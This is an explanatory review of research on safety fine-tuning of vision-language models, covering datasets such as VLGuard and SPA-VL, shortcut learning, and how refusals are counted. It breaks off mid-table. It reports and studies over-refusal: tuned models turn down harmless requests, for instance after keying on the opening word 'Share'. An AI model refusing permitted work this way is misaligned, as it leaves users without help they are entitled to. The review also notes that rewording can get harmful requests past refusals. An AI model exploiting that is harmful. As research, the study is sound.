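# Shortcut learning and over-prudence from safety fine-tuning of vision-language models

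## How vision-language models are trained to refuse, and how refusals are counted

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers use safety fine-tuning to teach these models to refuse harmful requests. They train the model further on examples that pair harmful requests with refusals, usually mixed with ordinary questions and answers. The method works well by the usual measures, and a few thousand examples can take an open model from answering most of the harmful requests in a test to answering almost none. But the tuned models also refuse many harmless requests, a fault called over-prudence, over-refusal or exaggerated safety.

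Researchers disagree about what causes over-prudence. One possible cause is shortcut learning, in which a model learns a rule that predicts the right label in its training data without using what makes the label right. For example, it might learn to refuse based on the first word of a request. Another possibility is that the training makes a model more likely to refuse any request. Most of the experiments used small open models from 2023 and 2024, and the results depend heavily on what the training data contained and how the experimenters counted refusals.

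### Encoder, connector and language model

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes modern VLMs as having three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into small patches, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a vector (a list of numbers). A connector converts these vectors into a form that a language model can process alongside words. The language model then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

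Much of the research on safety fine-tuning uses LLaVA, a family of open models introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, and its language model is Vicuna, an open chat model. In the first version, the connector is a single matrix W that converts the encoder's image features Z into H = W · Z, a sequence of vectors, each the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model therefore processes an image as extra tokens. LLaVA-1.5, the version used in most of the safety studies, replaces the matrix with a small neural network.

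Qwen 2.5 VL, which *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes, still uses this design. It passes image features through a small network and places them in the language model's context like any other token. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, one of the models in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), instead adds cross-attention layers, which let the language model draw on the image features without receiving them as tokens.

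Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they froze the encoder and the language model and trained only W, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. In the second, they kept the encoder frozen and trained W and the language model together on 158,000 instructions with answers. The loss, which training minimizes, covers only the answer tokens. The second stage can therefore change any behavior of the language model, including its tendency to refuse, and the answers in the data determine the direction of the change.

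### Why image instruction data contain almost no refusals

A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote those 158,000 answers. Liu and colleagues gave it captions and object positions for everyday photographs and had it write questions and answers as if it could see them. For the conversations, their prompt allowed only questions that GPT-4 could answer with confidence. This rule helped keep the answers accurate, but it also left little room for refusals in the data.

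Other instruction sets have the same gap. In *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) observe that nearly all replies in such data follow the instruction in as much detail as possible, and that open VLMs, especially those from academic groups, get hardly any safety examples during training. They call the resulting tendency to answer everything "compliance bias". Such a VLM inherits any readiness to refuse from its language model, which developers had usually already trained to refuse harmful text. Meta, however, gave Llama-3.2-90B-Vision its own safety training after adding the image parts.

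Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, measured how much of a language model's tendency to refuse survives training on images. They put the same text questions, without any image, to Vicuna-7B and to LLaVA-1.5-7B, which builds on it. Training on images had made the model more willing to answer both unsafe and harmless questions. On a test called XSTest, Vicuna answered 9.5% of the unsafe questions and LLaVA-1.5 answered 26.5%. For harmless questions that merely sound alarming, the share answered rose from 74.0% to 91.2%.

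Harmful examples in the training data explain part of this. A classifier flagged 247 in LLaVA's data, but retraining without them only lowered the 26.5% to 22.5%. Zong and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes a language model forget its safety training. In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) instead blame the presence of an image in the input.

### VLGuard and SPA-VL

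To repair the damage, Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, which they present as the first public safety data set for VLMs and which later studies took as their starting point. Its training part has 2,000 images, 977 harmful and 1,023 safe according to the main text (a table in the appendix has the two numbers the other way round). They come from existing collections: private photographs, hateful and political memes, pictures of weapons or alcohol, and deceptive advertisements. A version of GPT-4 that accepts images judged whether each picture was harmful and wrote the accompanying requests and answers. This gives three kinds of training pair:

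- Safe-safe: a harmless image and a harmless question, with an ordinary answer.
- Safe-unsafe: the same harmless image and a harmful request, with a refusal.
- Unsafe-unsafe: a harmful image and a request about it, with a refusal.

For example, one photograph of a beer is paired with a question about the brand, which the model should answer, and with a request for help making fake identity papers, which it should refuse. Wang and colleagues call pairs with an unsafe image "unsafe-unsafe". Zong and colleagues call them "unsafe", which is more accurate because the label depends on the image, and the text can be as innocent as a question about what the picture shows. The dataset has about 3,000 pairs, two thirds of which end in a refusal. The labels contain some noise, since a team member who checked 100 samples blind agreed with GPT-4's judgement on 81.

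Zong and colleagues tried two ways of fine-tuning with VLGuard. Mixed fine-tuning adds VLGuard to the model's ordinary instruction data and trains on the combined set during the instruction stage. For LLaVA-1.5, VLGuard makes up 0.3% of that set. Post-hoc fine-tuning briefly trains the finished model on VLGuard plus 5,000 ordinary examples. This takes less than an hour on two A100 graphics processors for the model with 7 billion parameters.

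Before tuning, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 87.5% of VLGuard's harmful requests about safe images. After tuning with either recipe, it answered 0.9%. For harmful images, the share fell from 72.6% to 0.9% with mixed training and 0.2% with post-hoc training. Training on text-only safety examples had much less effect, and the model still answered 85.1% of the harmful requests about safe images.

The 5,000 ordinary examples were needed to limit refusals of harmless questions. The model that Zong and colleagues trained answered 91.2% of XSTest's harmless questions before any safety training, only 41.6% after training on VLGuard alone, and 80.8% after training on VLGuard with the ordinary examples added.

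SPA-VL (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is much larger and has a different form. Each of its 100,788 samples consists of an image, a question and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The answers came from 12 models, and GPT-4V picked the better of each pair for harmlessness and helpfulness. A rejected answer therefore need not be harmful, and a chosen one need not be a refusal. An automatic classifier rated 11.7% of the chosen answers and 42.2% of the rejected ones as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on these preferences with two standard methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates answers and training reinforces those that score well.

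### What the training objective rewards

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, write safety fine-tuning as a single problem. Training looks for the model weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

ℓᵤ(θ; Dᵤ) + γ · ℓᵣ(θ; Dᵣ)

Dᵤ, the unsafe data, contains harmful requests with their images and, in supervised training, the refusals the model should give. Dᵣ, the data to retain, can contain harmless requests from the safety set, ordinary instruction data, or both. The term ℓᵤ rewards the model for assigning high probability to each token of the refusal when the input is an unsafe example. The term ℓᵣ rewards it for still giving normal answers to normal requests. The weight γ ≥ 0 sets how much ℓᵣ counts relative to ℓᵤ.

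In the VLGuard recipes, the ratio of refusals to ordinary answers in the data largely serves the purpose of γ. Post-hoc training uses roughly 2,000 refusals and 6,000 ordinary answers. Training on VLGuard alone leaves refusals in the majority, which leads to the 41.6% on XSTest.

Neither term measures harm. The loss depends only on the probability the model gives the target text, however the model arrives at it. A model could reach a low loss by working out what a request would lead to, or by reacting to an irrelevant feature that happens to accompany the refusals in Dᵤ and is rare in Dᵣ. Such a link between an irrelevant feature and the label is called a spurious correlation.

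### Shortcuts, and why training finds them first

Machine learning researchers knew about shortcut learning in image classification long before anyone tuned VLMs for safety. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Its best-known example is a network that classifies cows well in ordinary photographs but fails when the cow stands on a beach, because most cows in its training pictures stood on grass and the network had come to rely on the grass. An ordinary test cannot expose this because its pictures come from the same source as the training data, so its cows stand on grass too. Only a test that separates the animal from its usual surroundings can show whether the network relies on the cow or the grass. Geirhos and colleagues argue that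 collecting more data does not solve the problem by itself, since very large data sets still contain systematic biases.

When several rules fit the same data equally well, networks tend to learn the easy ones. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. It could have used shape, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. But the stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two, and the network learned the position. When the shapes moved to other corners, its accuracy dropped to chance. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) similarly describes networks as learning easier features in place of meaningful ones, as long as the easier features are enough to classify correctly.

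Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, offers a plausible explanation for this preference for simple cues. It repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. A cue that looks nearly the same in every example, such as a green background or a particular word, shifts the same weights the same way each time, so the changes add up quickly. A concept such as "this request would help someone commit fraud" can take thousands of forms, and several layers of the network may have to change together before the network can use it to predict anything. So the simple cue usually lowers the loss first.

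Once a model can predict the labels from a cue, the pressure to learn anything further fades. With the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, the gradient with respect to the model's output score for that label has size 1 − p. This is 0.5 for a model that is guessing between two labels and 0.01 for one that is already 99% sure of the correct label. If the cue holds throughout the training data, the model becomes sure from the cue alone, which leaves little gradient from which to learn the concept. Examples in which the cue points to the wrong label keep the gradient large, so their number in a safety data set matters a good deal.

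### Counting refusals

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The benign refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Lower is better for both. Some papers instead report the share of harmless requests that the model answers. Converted to benign refusal rates, the XSTest figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B are 8.8% before tuning and 19.2% after the post-hoc recipe.

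The simplest way to count refusals is keyword matching. A program searches each answer for phrases from a list, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot answer", and treats any answer without them as a successful attack. This method wrongly counts an answer that apologises and then complies as a refusal, and a harmless answer that misses the point of the request as a successful attack.

The alternative is to have another language model judge the answers. Chen and colleagues combine the two approaches. They first set aside the refusals, then use a judge model to check whether each remaining answer relates to the harmful request, and count only the related ones as unsafe. But the judge model that Wang and colleagues tried did not classify some topics in the test sets as harmful, so it gave lower attack success rates than keyword matching.

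Results from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Zong and colleagues report an ASR of 90.4% for the untuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on the FigStep test, while Wang and colleagues report 100% and Guo and colleagues report 65.6% for the same model and test. Comparisons within one paper are much more reliable.

An invented example shows why one needs both rates. Suppose that models A and B each receive 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

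| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 99 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Attack success rate | 1% | 1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 495 of 9,900 | 4,950 of 9,900 |
| Benign refusal rate | 5% | 50% |
| Share of all refusals that were justified | 17% | 2% |

The two models would score the same on a safety test made up only of harmful requests. But model B turns away half of its ordinary users, and its refusals are very weak evidence that a request was harmful. The models differ in discrimination, meaning how well their refusals distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Safety training can also lower the ASR by making a model more likely to refuse any request, without improving discrimination. This is a threshold shift, and at its extreme the model refuses everything and has an ASR of zero.

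Four test sets recur in the research:

- MM-SafetyBench measures how often a model answers harmful requests that come with an image. It has 5,040 of them, across 13 scenarios such as illegal activity and hate speech.
- FigStep measures how often a model answers when the harmful content is in the image as written text. It covers 500 questions on 10 forbidden topics.
- XSTest measures over-prudence in text, with 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). It also has 200 unsafe questions, so that a model cannot do well by answering everything.
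- MOSSBench measures over-prudence on harmless requests that include an image.

MM-SafetyBench and FigStep contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on both.

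## The view that fine-tuning teaches models to refuse particular words

Chen and colleagues argue that safety fine-tuning on VLGuard creates a shortcut based on the first word of a request. Certain opening words in the training data nearly always come with a refusal, so a model can learn to refuse any request that begins with one of them, regardless of the rest. They call the result a "safety mirage" because the tuned models do very well on safety tests for reasons that have little to do with harm.

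Chen and colleagues' main evidence comes from the harmless requests in VLGuard. After mixed fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 4.48% of these requests in their original wording, but 91.76% when the researchers rewrote them to begin with "Share". They first released the work in 2025, and the machine learning conference ICLR published it in 2026.

### How "share" comes to predict a refusal

The argument starts from a distinction between core and spurious features of a request. Core features, such as the word "crime", carry the meaning. Spurious features are words that a user could replace without changing what they are asking for. The opening word is often spurious. For example, "Share the drink type in the image" and "Tell me the drink type in the image" call for the same answer.

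Chen and colleagues counted the first words of VLGuard's training requests, separately for the safe requests, which are answered, and the unsafe ones, which are refused. "Can" and "share" both stand out among the unsafe requests. "Can" also opens some safe requests, but "share" opens none, so a model could refuse every training request that begins with "share" without making a mistake.

The imbalance is probably an accident. GPT-4 wrote VLGuard's requests, and language models tend to reuse phrasing when they write hundreds of requests from similar instructions. Each request has the right label, so a reviewer would notice the problem only by counting words across the whole set, not by checking examples one at a time.

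A hypothetical example shows how strong such a cue can be. Suppose a safety set has 300 requests and 200 of them are refused, roughly VLGuard's proportion. The developers then add 700 ordinary requests, all with normal answers.

| Opening word (invented counts) | Refusals in safety set | Answers in safety set | Answers in ordinary data | Percentage refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Share" | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
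| "Can" | 60 | 10 | 50 | 50% |
| Any other word | 120 | 90 | 650 | 14% |
| All requests | 200 | 100 | 700 | 20% |

A model that ignored the request would minimize its average loss by giving refusal a probability of 20%. Its loss on each refusal would then be −log 0.2, or about 1.6 (counting only the choice between refusing and answering). If it learns to react to "share", its loss on those 20 examples falls almost to zero. "Can" is much less useful, because half of the requests that begin with it get an answer, so the model has to use the rest of the sentence to tell which ones to refuse.

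Adding more ordinary data does not necessarily help. In this example, adding 40 ordinary requests that began with "share" would cut the figure for "share" from 100% to 33%, but adding 40,000 that began with other words instead would leave it at 100%. This may be why mixed fine-tuning, which combines VLGuard with a far larger set of ordinary instructions, did not prevent the effect.

VLGuard's refusals are also regular, with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request". A fixed first word in the request therefore predicts a fixed first phrase in the answer, which is a very simple pattern for a language model to learn. Training on the stock phrase may itself make models refuse harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), which studies text-only models, splits the training answers into a refusal statement and an explanation, and finds that the statement contributes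 significantly to such refusals.

### Rewriting harmless requests

A count shows only that a shortcut is available. To test whether the models use it, Chen and colleagues reworded harmless requests about harmless images to begin with "Share". The reworded requests are still harmless, so a model that judges harm should answer them as readily as the originals. The figures below use one rewrite per request, so the high rates do not come from trying many versions until the model refuses one.

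All the tuned models in the table were fine-tuned on VLGuard. SPA-VL was used only as a second source of test requests. The rows marked "LoRA" refer to low-rank adaptation, a way to fine-tune with fewer computing resources. LoRA leaves a weight matrix fixed and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two much thinner matrices. This limits how complicated the correction can be.

| LLaVA-1.5 model | VLGuard, original wording | VLGuard, "Share" | SPA-VL, original wording | SPA-VL, "Share" |
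|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no safety tuning | 0.36% | 0.36% | 14.72% | 9.81% |
| 7B, mixed | 4.48% | 91.76% | 68.68% | 98.87% |
| 7B, post-hoc | 2.69% | 90.83% | 60.38% | 100.0% |
| 7B LoRA, no safety tuning | 0.18% | 0.18% | 15.47% | 12.45% |
| 7B LoRA, mixed | 3.05% | 89.93% | 59.25% | 97.36% |
| 7B LoRA, post-hoc | 3.41% | 95.14% | 62.26% | 99.62% |
| 13B, no safety tuning | 0.54% | 0.72% | 19.62% | 14.34% |
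| 13B, mixed | 4.84% | 92.63% | 58.87% | 97.74% |
| 13B, post-hoc | 2.69% | 76.08% | 56.98% | 98.49% |
| 13B LoRA, no safety tuning | 0.72% | 0.54% | 19.25% | 12.83% |
| 13B LoRA, mixed | 3.05% | 92.45% | 63.40% | 98.87% |
| 13B LoRA, post-hoc | 3.41% | 79.68% | 61.13% | 99.62% |

*Benign refusal rates reported by Chen and colleagues.*

The effect appears in every safety-tuned model and in no untuned model. On VLGuard, the smallest rise is from 2.69% to 76.08%, for the 13B model with post-hoc tuning. With mixed tuning, the larger model is no better than the smaller one. Using LoRA also makes little difference, so a restricted change to the weights is enough to encode the shortcut.

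The same models seem much less over-prudent when the requests keep their original wording. The mixed-tuned 7B model refuses fewer than one in twenty of VLGuard's own harmless test requests. Those requests open in the same ways as the training requests, so they can't reveal whether the model relies on the openings, and a developer who tested only on them might reasonably conclude that over-prudence was under control.

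The dependence on wording is also dangerous, since a tuned model can fail to refuse a harmful request because of its phrasing.

### Masking the word and changing the image

Chen and colleagues also measured the effect of single words in the request by replacing one token at a time with a blank placeholder and recording how the probability of a refusal changed. If the model relies on a word, blanking it out should change that probability a lot.

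In the 7B model with mixed tuning, masking "Share" in harmless VLGuard requests that began with that word significantly lowered the probability of a refusal. The model refused "Share the drink type in the image" but answered normally when the first word was masked. Both versions included "drink type", the information the user wanted.

In another test, Chen and colleagues changed only the VLGuard images, by adding random noise, blurring them or shifting their colours. The mixed-tuned 7B model still refused between 90.86% and 91.22% of the requests beginning with "Share", compared with 91.76% for the original images. It refused between 4.30% and 4.66% of the same requests in their original wording. The post-hoc model's refusal rate for the "Share" requests also varied little, from 90.29% to 91.19%.

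They take this to mean that the shortcut depends strongly on text. The result does rule out an accidental effect of image quality. But all these changes preserve the content of the picture (a blurred beer is still recognisably a beer), so the test cannot show whether the objects in an image also affect refusals. The objects may well have an effect, since Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* that simple pixel statistics almost perfectly separate VLGuard's safe and unsafe images.

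### Whether the word itself is responsible

The rewriting test doesn't isolate the effect of the word "Share." Rewriting a question to begin with that word also makes it a command, usually changes the word order, and may produce a slightly odd request. Any of these changes could make a model refuse.

Results from the untuned models address part of this worry. Given the same rewritten requests, they refused almost none of those from VLGuard. On SPA-VL, the rewrite even lowered their refusal rates, for example from 14.72% to 9.81% for the 7B model. Something in the safety tuning therefore causes the tuned models' reaction, rather than a tendency of LLaVA in general to treat the new wording as harmful.

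Two comparisons suggest that pairing requests with refusals in training causes the rise in refusals of harmless requests, which extra training alone does not explain. Chen and colleagues trained another version of LLaVA-1.5-7B after using a safety classifier to remove unsafe examples from its ordinary data. Its training included no VLGuard refusals, and it refused 0.36% of VLGuard's harmless requests with either wording. Models trained on VLGuard by unlearning, which also leaves out the refusals, showed only a small rise.

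A tuned model might also refuse any request that opens differently from the harmless examples in its training data. That would be a shortcut too, but not one specific to the word "share". The masking test counts against this explanation. Masking the first word leaves the fragment "the drink type in the image", which is if anything less like a normal training request, yet the model becomes more willing to answer.

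However, masking cannot separate the effect of the word "share" from the effect of phrasing the request as a command, because removing the verb removes both. The cleanest test would be to rewrite the same questions with other commands, such as "Name" or "Describe", and see whether refusals stay low. If refusals rose as much as with "Share", the model would have learned to refuse commands, and the word count would be a poor explanation of its behavior.

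Some indirect evidence comes from another model that Chen and colleagues examined. It was trained on a different dataset, SPA-VL, using the reinforcement learning method PPO. In this model, the word linked to refusals was "what", and beginning harmless requests with it raised the refusal rate from about 39% to about 79%. A request that begins with "what" is normally a question, so commands cannot be the cause here. "What" also has no more to do with harm than "share" does. The best explanation for both results is that each model picked up a cue from its own training data.

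The comparison is imperfect because the two models differ in their training method as well as their data. The rise is also smaller, about 40 percentage points instead of 87. Still, the result makes it much less likely that the whole effect is peculiar to one word or one data set. A direct test would be to add harmless requests beginning with "share" to VLGuard, retrain the model, and check whether the effect disappears.

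### Evidence from newer models

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023. Chen and colleagues tested only one family of VLMs, and they list the restriction to models of 7 and 13 billion parameters as a limitation. A more capable language model might need fewer examples to learn what makes a request harmful, and so rely less on a cue like "share".

Studies of text-only models suggest that the general problem has persisted since LLaVA-1.5, though they do not repeat the "Share" test. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined the harmless parts of harmful training requests. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video contains the phrase "Can you help me" and the harmless activity of creating a video. Because training pairs the whole request with a refusal, the model can learn to associate these parts with refusing too.

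A test of this view used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful training requests, removing the harmful intent and keeping everything else. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. The test included only rewrites that GPT-4o would answer. A version of Llama-3-8B without safety training refused 3.63% of these harmless requests. After safety fine-tuning with ordinary data mixed in, it refused 71.37%.

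Xue and colleagues then had GPT-4o rephrase the harmless requests in three ways, each further from the training examples. In the first, GPT-4o kept every object and action but could change the wording. In the second, it could drop one detail, and in the third, any number of details. The tuned model refused 70.56%, 64.26% and 45.38% of the requests respectively, while the untuned model refused between 2% and 4% each time.

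These numbers support the idea that fine-tuning ties harmless features to refusals, but they don't fit well with the narrower claim that exact words trigger them. Refusals fell by less than one point after the first rephrasing, which changed words and sometimes the opening verb, but fell much more when the subject matter changed. The tuned Llama seems to have learned to refuse requests whose content resembles its harmful training examples, which is a broader rule than refusing requests that begin with a certain word. Both findings can be true, because a word such as "share" that never appears with an answer may be a strong cue by itself, while most words matter only as part of a familiar topic.

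The best evidence from a test that changes only one word comes from Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They tested eight recent models from the Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2, Gemma 4 and Phi-4 families, using text alone. In harmless requests that a model had refused, they replaced one suspicious-sounding word with a synonym that has no link to harm, and a separate judge checked that the meaning had not changed. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an inert word changed it by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error.

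Individual words can still lead current models to refuse a harmless request, though editing a request does not have this effect by itself. When Zhang and colleagues added sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes to harmless requests, refusals by Qwen3.5-4B rose by 37 points compared with neutral words of the same length. In nearly all of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. It may have misread the request, but it was responding to the word's meaning. Refusing to name a drink because the sentence starts with "Share" is a stranger mistake, since "share" does not sound dangerous. Without the safety data of these eight models, one cannot tell whether their sensitive words became cues in the way that Chen and colleagues describe.

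Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) connect such words to training more directly in *DeShortcut-Align*, which studies text-only models that reason at length before answering. Ordinary safety fine-tuning raised the average rate at which models refused benign requests on three test sets. The rate rose from 1.67% to 48.67% for a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, from 3% to 45% for the 14B version, and from 12.33% to 43% for Qwen3-4B.

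They looked for the words responsible by masking each word of a harmful request and measuring how much the probability of refusal changed, much as Chen and colleagues had done. The high-scoring words were typically technical terms such as "exploit", which appear often in both safety data and ordinary computer security work. Adding harmless training examples that contained these words cut the 7B model's refusals from 48.67% to 28%, while adding examples built around randomly chosen words cut them to 35.33%. The choice of words therefore mattered, but random words still produced almost two thirds of the improvement, presumably because the model saw more harmless requests of a similar kind.

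Liu and colleagues' reinforcement learning results also fit the idea that models learn easy cues first. During roughly the first 40 training steps, the reward rose quickly, and refusals of harmless requests increased with it. Over the next 60 steps, the reward was already close to its maximum, but these refusals kept increasing, which they attribute to a growing reliance on sensitive words. The training signal then became very weak, leaving little pressure to learn a better rule.

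There is less evidence on newer VLMs. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) finds that harmful text is still the main trigger for refusals in Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, and that harmful images alone rarely cause them. These models could therefore use word-based shortcuts, but it is not yet known whether a neutral opening word like "share" can trigger a refusal in a current VLM.

### How much over-prudence the words explain

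Even if real, the "Share" effect does not show that opening words cause most of the refusals users meet, because people rarely begin a question about a photograph with "Share". If 1% of harmless requests did so and the rest resembled VLGuard's, the mixed-tuned 7B model would refuse 0.99 × 4.48% + 0.01 × 91.76%, or about 5.4% of them, which is less than one percentage point above the original 4.48%. Cues of this sort would produce widespread over-prudence only if the model had learned many of them, or a few that are common in everyday requests.

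The SPA-VL results show the same thing with real data. Before any rewriting, safety tuning raised the 7B model's refusals of harmless SPA-VL requests by 54 points, from 14.72% to 68.68%. Adding "Share" raised them another 30 points. On VLGuard, the rewrite had the larger effect, adding 87 points to the 4 from tuning.

| Mixed-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLGuard | SPA-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals by the untuned model, original wording | 0.36% | 14.72% |
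| Rise after safety tuning, original wording | 4 points | 54 points |
| Further rise after rewriting with "Share" | 87 points | 30 points |

Chen and colleagues present word shortcuts as an explanation of over-prudence in general, and other VLGuard cues may indeed cause refusals of the SPA-VL requests, with "can" an obvious candidate. Breaking down the 68.68% by opening word would show how much these cues matter. The explanation would be much stronger if refusals were concentrated among a few opening words, whereas an even spread would mean that the tuning had made the model more cautious about unfamiliar requests of every kind.

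A result from Xue and colleagues suggests that the second possibility deserves attention. Before safety tuning, their Llama 3 model refused none of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test. After tuning on a mix of safety data and about 22,000 general examples, it refused 95.75% of them, although the words in a sum about apples or bus fares seem unlikely to have come from a harmful request. When 248 harmless rewrites of the harmful training requests replaced the general examples, the model refused only 0.99% of the problems. The rewrites, which broke the link between familiar wording and refusal, were therefore much more effective at preventing these refusals than a far larger set of unrelated examples.

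## The view that fine-tuning only restores a readiness to refuse

Wang and colleagues argue that the content of safety data hardly matters. In an experiment reported in April 2025, they replaced the answers to 2,000 harmless questions about medical images with refusals, then mixed these examples with 5,000 ordinary ones. After training on this mixture, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 5.60% of the harmful requests in MM-SafetyBench, down from 96.37%. Its ASR on FigStep fell from 100% to 0.20%.

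They explain this by compliance bias, the habit of answering that a VLM picks up from its instruction data. They think the model keeps its language model's ability to recognise a harmful request, and that safety fine-tuning only makes it willing to refuse again. In their view, almost any refusals can teach this if there are enough of them.

### A judgement of harm and a bias against refusing

The claim is easier to examine as a formula. Suppose that the log-odds of a refusal (the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of answering) are

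h(x) + b

Here h(x) is the language model's estimate of how harmful the request x is, and b is its general readiness to refuse. In these terms, training on images does not change h but lowers b for any request that comes with an image, and safety fine-tuning raises b again.

Suppose, for illustration, that h is 4 for harmful requests and −4 for harmless ones. If image training has pushed b down to −7, the model refuses about 5% of harmful requests and almost no harmless ones. Raising b to 0 makes it refuse 98% of harmful requests and only 2% of harmless ones. This threshold shift does little damage because the model could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If h were 1 and −1 instead, b would have to be 3 for the model to refuse 98% of harmful requests, and it would then refuse 88% of harmless ones too.

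If this view is right, developers can change the content of the refusal examples without losing much safety, and the tuned model will distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as its language model always did.

### Changing VLGuard one feature at a time

Wang and colleagues first looked for the features of VLGuard that make it work. They fine-tuned four models with LoRA: LLaVA-1.5 in its 7B and 13B versions, and two versions of its successor LLaVA-NeXT, built on the language models Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Following the post-hoc recipe of Zong and colleagues, they added 5,000 random examples from LLaVA's instruction data. Then they changed one thing at a time:

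- Single turns: VLGuard often puts a harmless and a harmful question about the same picture into one conversation. The researchers split these conversations, so that the model no longer met the two questions together.
- Unsafe examples only: they removed VLGuard's harmless questions altogether.
- Unrelated images: they swapped VLGuard's pictures for random harmless ones from the ordinary data.
- Bare apology: they replaced every detailed refusal with one short sentence.
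- Random reasons: they used refusals that open by saying the request "goes against my programming to" and continue with a reason generated for harmless data, which need not fit the request.
- No ordinary data: they left out the 5,000 ordinary examples.

| Training data for LLaVA-1.5-7B | MM-SafetyBench ASR | FigStep ASR | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Unsafe XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
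| No safety tuning | 96.37% | 100% | 92.0% | 75.5% |
| VLGuard, unchanged | 0.18% | 0% | 77.2% | 96.5% |
| Single turns | 0.18% | 0% | 78.8% | 95.5% |
| Unsafe examples only | 0.18% | 0% | 76.8% | 96.0% |
| Unrelated images | 0.18% | 0% | 79.2% | 93.0% |
| Bare apology | 0.12% | 0% | 70.8% | 99.0% |
| Random reasons | 0.12% | 0% | 78.0% | 98.0% |
| No ordinary data | 0.05% | 0% | 52.0% | 99.0% |

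*Results reported by Wang and colleagues.*

The other three models behaved similarly. Their highest ASR on MM-SafetyBench after any of these changes was 2.80%, for the Llama-3 model with unsafe examples only.

The Llama-3 model was a clear exception. With unrelated images, it still answered 38.4% of FigStep's requests, although its ASR on MM-SafetyBench was 0.06%. VLGuard's memes and advertisements often contain writing, as FigStep's images do, and this model may have needed training examples that refuse such images. But the other three models did not need them, and a single run is too little to establish that this one did.

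The presence of an image seems to matter more than its content. Training on Zong and colleagues' text-only safety examples had little effect on how models responded to harmful requests paired with safe images. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, where training on text-only preference data cut a VLM's average ASR from 64.7% to 40.9% on text tests, but only from 95.4% to 90.8% on image-only tests. A habit of complying when an image is present would explain both results, although other text-only recipes have worked as well as training with images.

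The reasons in VLGuard's refusals also made little difference to the ASR. They may have helped a little with harmless questions:

| Model | Harmless XSTest questions answered, reasoned refusals | The same, bare apology | MM-SafetyBench ASR, reasoned refusals | The same, bare apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 77.2% | 70.8% | 0.18% | 0.12% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 77.6% | 78.0% | 0.36% | 0.42% |
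| LLaVA-NeXT, Mistral-7B | 87.6% | 86.4% | 0.18% | 0.24% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Llama-3-8B | 82.8% | 76.8% | 0.12% | 0.71% |

After training on the bare apology, two of the models answered about six percentage points fewer of the harmless questions, and the other two hardly changed. Six points on XSTest is 15 or 16 questions, so the evidence for a difference is weak. It is consistent with *Refuse without Refusal*, in which language models trained on the reasons without the apology refused fewer harmless requests and were about as safe.

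Leaving out the ordinary data had by far the largest effect. Without it, refusals made up about two thirds of the training set, and the four models answered only 43.2% to 61.6% of XSTest's harmless questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B also lost about five points of accuracy on ScienceQA.

Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern in a VLM they built on LLaMA-2 Chat. The model refused 21.2% of XSTest's harmless questions when they mixed VLGuard into the instruction data, and 73.2% when they trained it on VLGuard afterwards instead.

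Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn mostly from the proportion of refusals and little from the carefully written content. The ablations alone do not establish this. Every variant kept VLGuard's harmful requests and paired them with refusals, so a model that did learn about harm from the text could also have done well in all of them. The ASR was also so close to zero that better data could hardly have lowered it further. A stronger test would have to remove the harmful requests.

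### Refusing harmless medical questions

For that test, Wang and colleagues drew 2,000 conversations at random from LLaVA-Med, a dataset of conversations about biomedical images. They kept one question from each and replaced its answer with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request", leaving out the full stop and the marker that ends an answer. The model therefore learned how to begin a refusal but had to generate the rest itself.

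| Model | MM-SafetyBench ASR | FigStep ASR | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Unsafe XSTest questions refused |
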